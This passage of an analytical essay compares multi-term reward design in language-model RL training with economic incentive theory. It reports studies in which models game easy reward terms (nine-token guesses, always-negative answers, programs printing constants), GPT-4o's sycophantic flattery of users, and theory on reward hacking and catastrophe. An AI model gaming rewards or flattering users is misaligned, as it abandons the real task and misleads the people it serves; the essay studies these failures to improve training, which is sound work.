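| Middle | 65% | 45% | 55 | 58 | 61 |
| Terse | 40% | 100% | 70 | 60 | 52 |

The first number in each ratio is the weight on correctness. A developer might well prefer Middle, for instance because Terse's 40% accuracy is unacceptable and Careful, which rarely gives a short answer, costs too much to run. But Middle never has the highest score. Terse scores highest when correctness has less than two-thirds of the weight, and Careful scores highest when it has more. At exactly two-thirds, they tie slightly ahead of Middle.

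On a graph of correctness against brevity, Middle lies below the straight line from Careful to Terse, so a weighted sum that rewards both qualities can't select it. A weighted sum can select only policies on the outer edge of the convex hull, the shape that such lines enclose. GDPO has the same limit because it still adds the terms up after normalizing them.

However, a model that behaved like Careful on five-eighths of its answers and like Terse on the rest would average 65% correct and 50% short, which beats Middle's averages. If a developer cares only about averages, the weighted sum has lost nothing. But a user who gets a careful answer or a careless one at random may be worse off than one who gets a consistent compromise. If the developer cares about that, no weighted sum of these two averages expresses the developer's goal.

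The example also shows why changing a weight can seem to have no effect. Terse still wins when the weight rises from 50% to 65%, but a slightly higher weight switches the winner straight to Careful. Behaviour in the length experiment followed a similar pattern, hardly changing until the weight fell to 0.25, although Liu and colleagues didn't map which policies were available.

### Developers' reasons and firms' reasons

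Developers often add terms to a reward to offset a flaw in the main one, as the car dealerships did with their second bonus. The *Jais 3* penalties exist because a model can satisfy a rule-based check with repetition or padding. Developers also copy each other's rewards, as firms do with bonus plans. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), on training a Nemotron model for olympiad problems, largely follows the reward in *DeepSeekMath-V2* but changes the weights from 0.76 and 0.24 to 1 and 0, which drops the self-assessment term. Where Shao and colleagues introduce the original weights, they explain why a model should assess its own proofs honestly, but not why that term should have a weight of 0.24.

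Some reward terms can lower quality in pursuit of another goal, much as a firm may accept lower sales to reduce costs. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the model's results improved without a length constraint in the reward. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) keeps a length penalty to prevent unexpected behaviour, although the penalty slightly lowers capability.

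Other reasons concern the learning process and have no close equivalent in bonus plans. *Synthesize and Reward* keeps its secondary weights small so that they don't discourage the model from trying new approaches early in training. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) changes the weights during training: the maximum reward for format falls from 3 to 2, and the maximum for correctness rises from 2 to 3. Unlike companies setting bonuses, developers don't have to compensate a model for risk, stop it from leaving, or win a shareholder vote on its reward.

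Banker and Datar's formula gives a noisier measure a smaller weight. But when a developer sums the reward terms before normalizing them, a judge's random errors widen the spread of its term, so that term takes up more of the update and weakens the signal from an accurate verifier. GDPO reduces this effect by dividing the noisy term by its own spread, so the judge's noise doesn't shrink the verifier's term.

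An AI developer can repeat the same training with different weights, while a firm can't repeat a year of a manager's work, but published comparisons of weights tend to be small. *CAREAgent* (2026), a system that drafts doctors' orders, weights format, reasoning and answer at 1:3:6. In its developers' tests, these weights beat 1:1:1 and 1:6:3 on three datasets, by between 0.8 and 4.2 points. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to draw diagrams of business processes. Giving one quality three times the weight of the others didn't improve that quality, and the reward without the extra weight did better on every dimension. *When Rewards Disagree* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids hand-tuning by computing new weights for each group of answers. Its video model matched the accuracy of carefully tuned fixed weights with 13% to 39%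 fewer tokens. The *Synthesize and Reward* team chose the best of three learning rates for each model but gave every model the same five weights.

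## What models learn when trained on several reward terms

The distributor's branch managers put their time into the measures they could most easily turn green, whatever those measures were worth to the firm. This suggests that a language model trained on correctness and brevity will drift towards brevity, because it can shorten any answer at once but can't solve a hard problem at will. The pay evidence is much less useful for predicting how far the model will drift. Li and colleagues ran the most direct test, and their model gave the wrong answer in 8 tokens.

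### An easy term beside a hard one

The analysis begins with a simplified model of a single prompt, where the language model can do something useless, go for the auxiliary term, or attempt the real task. Each reward term is either 1 or 0. The chance that one answer satisfies both terms is $\eta$, and the chance that an attempt at the real task succeeds on the primary term when it doesn't satisfy both is $\rho$. The table uses $\eta=0.1$ and $\rho=0.9$, so attempts at the real task nearly always succeed.

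| Result | Going for the auxiliary term | Attempting the task |
|---|---|---|
| Earns both terms | 10% | 10% |
| Earns the auxiliary term only | 90% | 0% |
| Earns the primary term only | 0% | 81% |
| Earns neither | 0% | 9% |
| Average reward, equal sum | 1.10 | 1.01 |

A serious attempt is right 91% of the time and the easy option 10% of the time, but the easy option has the higher average reward because it always earns something. For two terms worth 1 each, the difference in average reward is $(1-\eta)(1-\rho)$, here 0.09.

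Li and colleagues call an aggregation rule *symmetric* if swapping the scores on the two terms never changes the total. They prove that any symmetric rule that rewards satisfying one term, and never gives less for satisfying both, leads GRPO to the easy option with a probability that approaches 1. This holds from any starting point as long as $\eta$ and $\rho$ are below 1. In one of their calculations, the model starts by choosing the serious attempt 45% of the time and the easy option 5% of the time. The probability of the serious attempt rises at first and then falls toward 0, so the run would have looked healthy to a developer who checked early.

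The theorem describes the average update in a model with three options, and it covers only where training ends up. Training can take very long to get there, and one calculation with $\eta=0.8$ and $\rho=0.5$ needed a million updates.

If the developer cares only about the primary term, taking the easy option is a failure whenever serious attempts have some chance of success. But if the developer really does value brevity at a tenth of correctness, and serious attempts succeed 5% of the time, giving up and being brief is the better choice. The hotel owner with perfect measures was in the same position.

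### Results on mathematics and code

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on hard mathematics problems for 500 steps, then gave each model four attempts at each of 1,498 new problems. The auxiliary term rewarded any answer under 200 tokens. The solve rate below is the share of problems the model solved in at least one attempt. The figures are for Qwen3-4B.

| Training reward | Solve rate | Average length in tokens |
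|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.076 | 497 |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 |
| Equal sum of correctness and brevity | 0.220 | 9 |
| 0.9 × correctness + 0.1 × brevity | 0.213 | 9 |
| Each term normalized separately, then added | 0.217 | 9 |
| Brevity counts only if the answer is correct | 0.581 | 175 |

Under all three sums, the model stopped working through the problems and wrote only a guess. It still solved more problems than the untrained model, probably because the untrained model averaged 497 tokens under a limit of 512 and often ran out before reaching an answer. The fair comparison is with the model trained only on correctness, which solved almost three times as many problems.

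Another auxiliary term, faulty by design, rewarded any final answer below zero, although only about 5% of the problems have one. When trained on an equal sum, Qwen3-4B gave a negative answer every time and its solve rate fell to 0.041. The programming version gave a bonus to programs that finished within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program did. After Qwen3-4B was trained on the equal sum, 91% of its programs exited immediately, and its solve rate was 0.108, against 0.593 when trained on correctness only. One sample program printed a constant without reading its input.

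Models trained on several reward terms can neglect some tasks, as workers on bonus plans do, but to a greater extent than the pay evidence suggested. Factory workers on a quantity bonus still had a defect rate of only 1.6%, and English doctors let unpaid checks fall only a few points below trend, even though the work that suffered earned no bonus in either case. Qwen3-4B, by contrast, abandoned a task that carried 90% of the reward weight.

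Some of this comes from the design of the terms. The brevity bonus is the same for 9 tokens as for 199, and few developers would deliberately reward negative answers. The results were also milder on some other models. With an equally weighted sum and a 128-token limit, Llama-3.1-8B kept reasoning within the limit and got roughly 55% to 62% of single attempts right, compared with 77% after correctness-only training. Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest model in the study, fluctuated under the brevity bonus and finished at 58%, compared with 71%. With the negative-answer bonus, even this model dropped to 4% after matching correctness-only training for most of the run.

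### Why a small weight may not help

In experiments by Li and colleagues, giving the auxiliary term less weight delayed the model's collapse but did not prevent it. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with the negative-answer bonus at auxiliary weights from 0.1 to 0.5. At every weight, the model ended up giving almost nothing but negative answers and got 2% to 3% of problems right on a single attempt, compared with 31% after correctness-only training.

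The arithmetic of GRPO explains much of this. Take a group of eight answers that are all wrong, one of which is short and earns the brevity weight $w$. The group's average is $w/8$ and its standard deviation is $\sqrt7\,w/8$, so the short answer's advantage is

$$A=\frac{w-w/8}{\sqrt7\,w/8}=\sqrt7\approx 2.65$$

The weight cancels, so the advantage is 2.65 whether $w$ is 0.1 or 0.5. A lone correct answer among seven failures gets the same advantage. The weight matters only when the group also contains a correct answer.

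| Group of eight | Answer | Advantage, weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Advantage, weights 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One short answer, none correct | Wrong but short | +2.65 | +2.65 |
| One correct long answer, one wrong short answer, six with neither quality | Correct but long | +2.63 | +1.73 |
| The same group | Wrong but short | −0.08 | +1.73 |

Groups without a correct answer are common on hard problems. Qwen3-1.7B got 6.8% of attempts right before training. If every problem were equally hard for it, 57% of its groups of eight would contain no correct answer, and the real share must be higher because problems differ in difficulty. Each of those groups that contains a short guess pushes the model towards guessing. As guesses replace serious attempts, the weight has an effect in fewer groups.

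Li and colleagues also calculated which weights are safe in their simplified model when no answer can satisfy both terms. If serious attempts succeed at least 75% of the time, any auxiliary weight below the primary one is safe. At a 50% success rate, the auxiliary weight can be at most 29% or 52% of the primary weight, depending on where the model starts. At 20%, even an auxiliary weight one thousandth of the primary weight is unsafe. A training set mixes easy and hard prompts, so a single weight would have to be safe for the hardest prompts.

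Training with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 did not collapse in one setting. Qwen3-4B with the negative-answer bonus finished with a solve rate of 0.616, close to the 0.634 of correctness-only training, and gave a negative answer only 4% of the time. With the same weights, Qwen3-1.7B's solve rate collapsed to 0.040. The larger model plausibly avoided this because it learned to solve more of the problems, so more of its groups contained a correct answer. Alternatively, training may have stopped before a collapse, since the 30B model seemed to train normally for a long time before it collapsed.

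Li and colleagues didn't test one fairly obvious fix, combining a small auxiliary weight with an update that skips the division by the standard deviation. They calculate that, without the division, a model would settle on serious attempts whenever the ratio of auxiliary to primary weight is below $\rho$. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, that means whenever serious attempts succeed more than about 11% of the time. But they trained models without the division only on the equal sum, and those models collapsed as the theorem predicts. So the study is strong evidence against relying on small weights under standard GRPO, and weaker evidence against small weights in general. The evidence on penalties for straying from the original model is also limited. A weak penalty didn't prevent the collapse and one a hundred times stronger stopped the model learning anything, but they tried nothing in between.

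### Paying for brevity only when the answer is right

Li and colleagues' own remedy is a gate. With $R_P$ for the primary term and $R_A$ for the auxiliary one, the reward is

$$R = R_P\cdot\frac{1+\lambda R_A}{1+\lambda}$$

At $\lambda=1$, a wrong answer earns 0 however short it is, a correct long answer earns 0.5 and a correct short one earns 1. In a group of eight wrong answers, a short one no longer earns more than the rest, because all eight earn 0. Li and colleagues prove that, in the simplified model, GRPO then converges to the serious attempt for any positive $\lambda$ and any starting point, as long as serious attempts sometimes succeed.

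Training with the gate shortened answers by 33% on Qwen3-1.7B and 44% on Qwen3-4B relative to correctness-only training, but lowered the solve rate by 3 to 5 percentage points. With the negative-answer bonus, the solve rate did not fall. The gate is also easy to tune. When Li and colleagues varied $\lambda$ sixteenfold on Qwen3-1.7B, single-attempt accuracy stayed between 25% and 28%, compared with 31% for correctness-only training and 12% for the equal sum.

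A gate requires the developer to know which term is primary. Li and colleagues automate the choice by training briefly on each term alone and picking the one that changes the model's behaviour least. They reason that a term with an easy shortcut will push the model into unusual behaviour. The method picked correctness in every test. They concede that a small change in behaviour doesn't guarantee that a term matches what the developer wants.

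Others have arrived at the same rule through experiments. In early experiments for *Think Right* (2025), favouring shorter answers sharply reduced accuracy, so the final reward favours brevity only in correct answers. *Learning When to Stop* (2025) tried a gentler method, shifting the length penalty so that it averaged zero, and found that the model could still become less accurate as its reasoning got shorter. This is to be expected if the update already subtracts the group's average, as GRPO does, because the shift then cancels out.

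A gate doesn't completely remove the competition between the terms. Suppose a group has five correct short answers, one correct long answer and two wrong ones. With $\lambda=1$ the average reward is 0.69, the correct long answer earns 0.5, and its advantage is −0.44, so the update makes a correct answer less likely because it was long. *DRPO* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a length penalty on correct answers lowers one answer's advantage from +1 to slightly below zero. This may be why the gate did less well on the Llama models, which got 66% and 63% of single attempts right with it, compared with 77% after correctness-only training.

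### A search agent with five terms

Verma describes a collapse that happened without anyone deliberately including a faulty reward term. The 4-billion-parameter model answered questions by searching Wikipedia. Its main reward term was *F1*, a score between 0 and 1 for how closely the words of an answer match the reference answer. Verma added a reward for answers supported by the passages the model had retrieved, and penalties for the number of searches, repeated queries and malformed search commands. The total reward was a weighted sum of these terms.

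The model answered 26.8% of held-out questions exactly right at step 500 but only 19.9% at step 1000, while its training score rose to about 0.50. It made about one search per question, and the retrieved passages supported 88% of its answers, so by every secondary measure it looked careful and efficient. At step 1302 the run broke down, with answers running into the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, but the breakdown returned at step 1416. Verma dates the split between reward and accuracy to step 1302, but on these figures accuracy had already fallen by step 1000.

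Verma's fix was also a gate, which multiplies the secondary terms by

$$F1\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-F1}}$$

The gate is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 at an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 at an F1 of 1. The benefit of a smooth curve over an on-off switch is that a partly right answer still earns some reward for good habits. Verma prefers the curve partly because it keeps the reward differentiable, but GRPO never differentiates the reward. Because the gate also multiplies the penalties, a completely wrong answer can include any number of wasted searches without being penalized. Verma warns that if a model is almost never right, the gate stays shut and the model learns nothing about the secondary qualities.

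This is one person's account of mostly single runs, and the measurements are unreliable. Verma's best model averaged 30.8% in one large evaluation and 23.1% in another, and Verma does not resolve the discrepancy. That 7.7-point gap is larger than the 6.9-point fall that marks the collapse, though the fall could still be real if both measurements used the same test. In a later comparison, a version without the gate did not collapse, but its performance declined. Verma also tried normalizing the terms separately, as GDPO does, but none of the four versions beat the gated sum. Verma calls this a clean negative result, though one version crashed and another ran out of memory.

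Training on F1 alone went worse than training on the ungated sum. It collapsed by about step 600, with the model flooding the search tool with queries. Verma's explanation is that the terms stop giving useful feedback at different times, so the extra terms can still separate answers in a group that F1 scores alike. This helps by keeping the model learning, but it then learns whatever the extra terms reward, which can be brevity when all eight answers in a group are wrong.

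### The update that flattered ChatGPT's users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem partly to the training reward.

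OpenAI trains its models on many reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". A few days earlier, according to Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company had said it focused too much on short-term feedback.

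When a bonus plan adds a measure, everyone can see which existing measures lose weight. A new reward term can dilute the others while their written weights stay the same, if the update normalizes the total reward by its standard deviation. Suppose the primary signal has a weight of 1 and the new one a weight of 0.5, and the two are uncorrelated, each with a standard deviation of 1. Adding the new signal raises the standard deviation of the total from 1 to about 1.12, so the primary signal's contribution to the update falls by about a tenth. OpenAI hasn't published its weights or its aggregation rule, so this example only illustrates how dilution could happen.

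A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, so the thumbs signal wasn't arbitrary like the bonus for negative answers. Its flaw was that people sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and the primary signal had been compensating for that.

The checks before release missed the problem for a related reason. The new model was popular in a trial with a small number of users, but popularity was close to what the new signal rewarded. OpenAI's standard evaluations also looked good, but no evaluation required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive figures, a decision it now calls wrong. The account is the company's own early assessment. It doesn't include an experiment that removes only the thumbs signal, so we can't tell how much of the flattery came from the reward.

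OpenAI later responded by adding a term. For GPT-5, it scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal, according to a passage of the model's documentation quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card, which describes the model and its testing, reports significant advances in minimizing sycophancy.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces its models' unusually frequent mentions of goblins and gremlins to a reward signal for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which unintentionally gave higher scores to responses containing creature words. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that this personality produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", and that the habit then spread to other modes. In a firm, by contrast, behaviour rewarded in one branch doesn't usually spread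 to the others. OpenAI removed the signal, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause.

### Rewards with several terms that trained well

Many composite rewards work. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, trained small models on a plain sum of accuracy and correct format. On a set of school science questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B went from using the required format in 7% of answers to 100%, and its accuracy rose from 73% to 76%. On much harder questions, the same model gained slightly, but the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B dropped from 34% to 30%.

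Li and colleagues' simplified model leaves out the option of working properly on the task and also earning the auxiliary term every time. A format term allows both, since an AI model can reason at length and then put its answer in the right place. A tight length limit often doesn't, because the reasoning makes the answer long. The multitask model draws the same distinction between tasks that compete for effort and tasks that don't.

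In a test of tool calling, Liang and colleagues compared training on correctness alone with training that added a format term and then a length term. Correctness stayed roughly stable under the plain sum but dropped clearly under GDPO and under a reward that multiplied the terms together. The plain sum also made much less progress on format and length, so it may have put little pressure on correctness. The length term also favoured longer reasoning, so it gave the model no incentive to cut its reasoning short.

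A reward for brevity can also work well if a bare guess can't earn it. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) rewarded correctness and a length of 200 to 500 characters on school-level word problems. Solutions became nearly half as long, with no significant loss of accuracy. The lower limit keeps answers like "1" from earning the length reward. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) multiplies the reward by a factor based on an answer's length relative to the rest of its group. Its models wrote less and often did better than under standard GRPO. The rule works as a gate, because a wrong answer that earns zero still earns zero however short it is.

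Training can also reduce interference by applying each reward term to the tokens it concerns. A verifier for a tool call's format checks only a few tokens, but GRPO and GDPO apply the same advantage to every token in the answer. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a more targeted method, which learned faster and performed better than the alternatives tested on database queries, instructions with several constraints, and tool calls.

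Sometimes the main reward term needs other terms to balance it. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), a model trained only on whether its final answers were right stopped reasoning, and its answers shrank almost to nothing. Adding a rubric for the reasoning without a length penalty made the answers grow without limit. With all the terms, including the length penalty, answer length stayed stable.

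*How2Everything* (2026) trained models to write step-by-step instructions, with a main reward based on a judged score. Without a length term, Qwen3-8B scored 67 on the benchmark, and its answers were about one and a half times as long as the reference answers. With the length term, it matched the references' length and scored 49. *How2Everything* treated the higher score as the result of padding and kept the length term, although the drop would count as a large loss on the primary term if read like Li and colleagues' tables. A fall in the main score is a reliable warning only when that score is hard to inflate, which is true of an exact check of a mathematical answer but may not be true of a judge's opinion of a set of instructions.

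## Which assumptions of the multitask model hold for a trained model

When Qwen3-4B was trained on an equally weighted sum of correctness and brevity, its correctness in mathematics fell far more than the quality of the factory workers' output did. The multitask model predicts the direction of that change but not its size, so at least one of its assumptions probably fails for a trained model. Two papers formally apply the economic argument to AI, which makes the assumptions easier to inspect.

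### A reward that leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose reward depends on only some of them. All the attributes draw on the same limited resources. The robot does not get tired or need pay, and it keeps raising its reward for as long as it can.

In their example, the designers of a system that recommends posts care equally about advertising income, the quality of users' engagement, variety and the health of the community. Each attribute has a score, and the squares of the four scores can't add up to more than 100. The reward covers only income and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose income and engagement start at 1, variety and community health start at 7, and the system lowers the last two equally to raise the first two.

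| Stage | Income and engagement, each | Variety and community, each | Reward | Value to the designers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles, every attribute missing from the reward ends at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could lower one a little more and spend the freed resources on something it gets rewarded for. The loss may be harmless if nobody much minds it. Their stronger theorem, that any incomplete reward eventually leaves the person worse off, requires two further conditions. Changing the world far enough in any direction must become either impossible or bad, as happens when further gains are worth less and take more resources. At least one unrewarded attribute must also be able to fall very low. The second condition is doubtful for a mathematics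 answer, because an answer can't be worse than wrong.

They also study two remedies. If the robot can hold every unrewarded attribute steady, increases in its reward are real gains for the person it serves. A person can also revise the reward at regular intervals, each time choosing the attributes that currently bring the most value for the resources they use. The proof that this second method works assumes that the robot works slowly and never wastes resources. If the robot might ruin an unrewarded attribute for a negligible gain, the safest policy is to switch it off at once.

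Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, think it is unclear whether scenarios like this one are easy to avoid. In their model, a highly capable agent with a fixed objective about outcomes tends towards catastrophe, but random or simple behaviour is safe, and limiting the agent's capability by the right amount produces valuable results. Stopping the recommender midway gives 20, which shows the same thing on a small scale. Stopping a training run early can limit the harm from an imperfect reward, as a weak bonus does in a firm.

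### Five axioms and a distortion index

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) starts from five axioms. Four of them are that an answer has several qualities, the evaluation covers only some of them, the agent responds to the evaluation, and the agent's resources are finite. The fifth is that, for agents with tools, a fixed share of tool pairs each add a new quality, such as whether the agent passes one tool's output correctly to the other.

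Their agent divides a fixed budget of effort among the qualities, with diminishing returns on each. It behaves as if quality $i$ had the weight

$$\tilde w_i = \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)\,w_i$$

where $w_i$ is what the quality is worth to the developer and $r_i$ is its weight in the evaluation, or 0 if the evaluation misses it. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is how far the evaluation drives the agent, as opposed to goals it has absorbed from the developer. Wang and Huang prove that the agent puts less effort into every unevaluated quality than the developer would want. The unevaluated qualities lose the largest share of their weight, and the budget sends the lost effort elsewhere.

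Wang and Huang's *distortion index* is $D_i=\tilde w_i/w_i$. They claim that an evaluated quality gets too much effort when its index is above 1 and too little when it is below 1. A developer could calculate the index for a reward model before release. But 1 is the wrong dividing line. In one example, there are three qualities worth 1 each, the budget is 3, $\lambda=0.5$, and effort $e$ produces a quality level of $2\sqrt e$.

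| Weight in the evaluation | Distortion index | Ideal effort | Actual effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.00 | 1 | 2.06 |
| 1.5 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Not evaluated | 0.50 | 1 | 0.13 |

The middle quality has an index of 1.25 but gets too little effort because the top one takes so much of the budget. Here, a quality gets too little effort if its index is below about 1.39, and that threshold moves whenever any weight changes. The index still ranks the three qualities correctly, so it could help a developer decide where to look first.

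Wang and Huang also claim that reward hacking worsens without limit as agents get more tools. The number of tool pairs grows faster than the number of tools, so evaluators who can run only a few checks per tool cover a shrinking share of the qualities. But the damage need not grow as that share shrinks. Suppose every pair adds a quality, evaluators check three qualities per tool, and the other numbers match the top row above.

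| Tools | Qualities | Share evaluated | Value lost at $\lambda=0.5$ | Value lost at $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 210 | 29% | 19% | 47% |
| 50 | 1,275 | 12% | 19% | 66% |
| 500 | 125,250 | 1.2% | 5% | 89% |

At $\lambda=0.5$ the loss rises and then falls. When the evaluation covers almost nothing, it can divert only a little effort, and the agent follows the developer's goals elsewhere. The claim therefore holds in full only for an agent that has absorbed none of those goals. Wang and Huang suggest estimating $\lambda$ by comparing an agent's behaviour with and without evaluation. They also propose, as future work, giving one model more and more tools and measuring the qualities that nobody evaluates. If those qualities held steady, the prediction would be wrong.

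One judge's score can cover many qualities of an agent's work, because coverage depends on which qualities change the score. The developer's true objective, the sum of all the $w_iq_i$, is also a single number, and a judge that returned it exactly would cause no distortion. This contradicts Wang and Huang's claim that a single score covers only one dimension, however the judge arrives at it.

### What plays the part of effort

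A manager's budget is the hours in the day, and the obvious counterpart for a trained model is answer length, since a token used to check a step can't also explain it. However, the model that ended up writing nine-token answers had 512 tokens available. Wang and Huang's agent would have used its whole budget, because more effort always improves something. Correctness and brevity conflicted because of how the reward was defined, not because tokens were scarce.

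A higher token limit may not help even when length is scarce. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) treats a model's budget as the computing power it may use while answering, and proves that in its formal model a bigger budget produces more output without widening the range of mixes that a reward can bring about. A developer could test whether length was the constraint by repeating one training run with a much higher token limit and checking whether the neglected quality recovers.

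Training steps are a worse fit for the scarce resource in the multitask model. If steps were scarce, a model would master the easy term first and catch up on the hard one later. But the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model trained normally for most of its run before it collapsed, and Verma's search agent lost accuracy as training went on. There is some evidence that model capacity is the scarce resource, because a small weight on negative answers ruined Qwen3-1.7B but not Qwen3-4B. Limited capacity can't explain the 30-billion-parameter model's collapse, though, because that model had already learned to solve the problems.

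The strictest limit is probability. For each prompt, the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so any share that goes to guesses comes from other answers. The hotel manager spreads effort across tasks because the tenth hour on costs is more tiring than the first. For a model, the tenth percentage point of probability moved to guesses adds as much to the average reward as the first, so the average is highest when the model always gives the kind of answer with the highest reward. This is probably the main reason evidence from pay understates how far a model can shift toward one kind of answer.

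Developers can reintroduce something like a rising cost through *entropy regularization*, a bonus for keeping the probabilities spread out. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) models a language model whose best response is subject to this bonus. With a bonus of strength $\beta$, the best policy gives each kind of answer a probability proportional to $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is its average reward. In Li and colleagues' example, guessing earned 1.10 and a serious attempt 1.01. If those were the only options, guesses would get 71% of the probability at $\beta=0.1$ and over 99.9% at $\beta=0.01$. Behaviour should therefore change gradually with the weights when the bonus is strong enough, and without the bonus it should stay the same and then switch. If behaviour changed smoothly with the weights in long runs without the bonus, that would count against this explanation.

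The assumption of diminishing returns is also weak for a trained model. With 90% of the weight on correctness, Wang and Huang's formula would normally give correctness most of the effort. But half a solution to a hard problem usually earns nothing, so early effort goes unrewarded. Matějka and Ray's targets are a better guide here, because a manager far below a target also gains almost nothing from a small improvement. If this is right, partial credit for correct steps should reduce the neglect of correctness, provided the model can't earn that credit by guessing.

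### When one answer serves every term

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof requires that lowering an unrewarded attribute always frees resources. If careless reasoning also made the final answer wrong more often, a model rewarded for right answers would have no incentive to reason carelessly. Wang and Huang accept that effort spent on one quality can also improve a related quality that isn't evaluated. They expect this to weaken the distortion but not remove it, unless the two qualities are perfectly correlated.

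The multitask model uses a negative $k$ when effort on one task makes another easier, but it assumes the effect is the same in both directions, which needn't be true of trained models. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on correctness alone, its answers also got shorter, but adding a reward for brevity destroyed correctness. A developer who tested only the effect of correctness on length would have concluded that correctness and brevity improved together.

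To check whether two reward terms conflict, a developer has to train on each term alone and measure the score on the other. If training on each term raises the other's score, the multitask model predicts little conflict when the developer trains on their sum. If a score collapsed anyway, that would be strong evidence against applying the multitask model to training.

### No cost of effort and no wage

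In a lecture printed in The Nobel Prizes (2018), Holmstrom explains that firms need performance pay because the work is a burden to the agent, at least beyond some base level. A model in training has no such burden. Longer answers use more of the developer's computing power, but they reduce the model's reward only if the developer adds a penalty. Researchers can also build a burden of effort into a scenario. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) tests whether agents follow the effort boundary that economic theory predicts for a team whose members each bear the full burden of their own effort but receive only a share of the return. That burden is part of the game the agents are playing and doesn't change how training works.

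A trained model has no cost of effort, so the advice to keep incentives weak has to be restated. Holmstrom and Milgrom's contractor does careful work for a fixed price because some work is pleasant, but a model learns nothing when every output earns the same reward. Under GRPO, shrinking the only reward term also changes nothing. The nearest equivalents to a weak incentive are fewer steps, smaller steps or a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model. The prediction that still applies is that light training on a measurable quality can beat heavy training when other qualities go unmeasured. Runs in which the unmeasured qualities held up however long training lasted would refute it.

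Employees can also resign, so a firm has to offer at least what they could earn elsewhere. A trained model can't turn down an update, so this requirement doesn't apply to it. In the multitask model the requirement affects only the salary, and the formulas for the weights hold without it. Matějka and Ray's argument that easy targets help a firm keep its managers doesn't carry over, because it depends on managers being able to leave.

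Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, point out that rewards to AI agents can be free and unbounded, whereas every bonus costs a firm money. In one of their examples, this freedom lets a designer bring about any outcome by scoring several agents on what they report about each other, provided the agents hold distinct beliefs. For their theory, a model has preferences if its choices are coherent enough to be described that way. Training with GRPO removes much of the designer's freedom to set rewards of any size.

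### Risk goes, but noise still matters

Removing risk aversion from the hotel example eliminates only one of the reasons for a low weight.

| Reason for a low weight | Best weight in the hotel example | Needs risk aversion? |
|---|---|---|
| Noise makes the manager's pay uncertain | $v/(1+\rho\sigma^2)$ | Yes |
| The task crowds out unmeasured work | $v_1-k\,v_2$ | No |
| The measure rewards the wrong mix of effort | 0.6 on profit, instead of 1 | No |
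| The manager can inflate the measure | $v/(1+s)$ | No |

With no risk aversion ($\rho=0$), the noisiest guest survey in the earlier table would get a weight of 1 instead of 0.25. Holmstrom and Milgrom say that risk aversion "is not essential" to their analysis. According to Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, when the agent doesn't mind risk and has enough money, the principal can in effect sell the project to the agent, who then keeps all the returns and so has every reason to choose well. The AI equivalent is to train on the true objective at full strength. This works only if the true objective can be measured, as an exact verifier might do when only the answer matters.

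Developers could train an AI to be risk-averse. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends this as a safety measure, using the same kind of utility curve that Holmstrom and Milgrom assume. One version of such an AI would prefer a 51% chance of about $394 to a 50% chance of controlling the universe, so modest payments could buy its cooperation. Forethought cites an experiment in which one pass over 32 examples made GPT-4o choose cautiously between gambles. Risk aversion would make the noise formula apply again to any money that developers paid an AI, but not to training rewards, because the update would still add up advantages in the same way.

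Noise can do harm in training for a different reason. In the standard model of pay (Gibbons, 2001, *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*), the agent acts before the events beyond its control occur, so it can't exploit them. A judge model's mistakes are largely in place before the answer exists, and they recur for thousands of answers, so the trained model can learn to exploit them.

Suppose the true quality of a model's possible answers varies with a standard deviation of 1, and the judge's lasting errors vary independently with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, both along normal curves. An answer that scores $x$ above average is then really better by only

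$$\frac{x}{1+\sigma^2}$$

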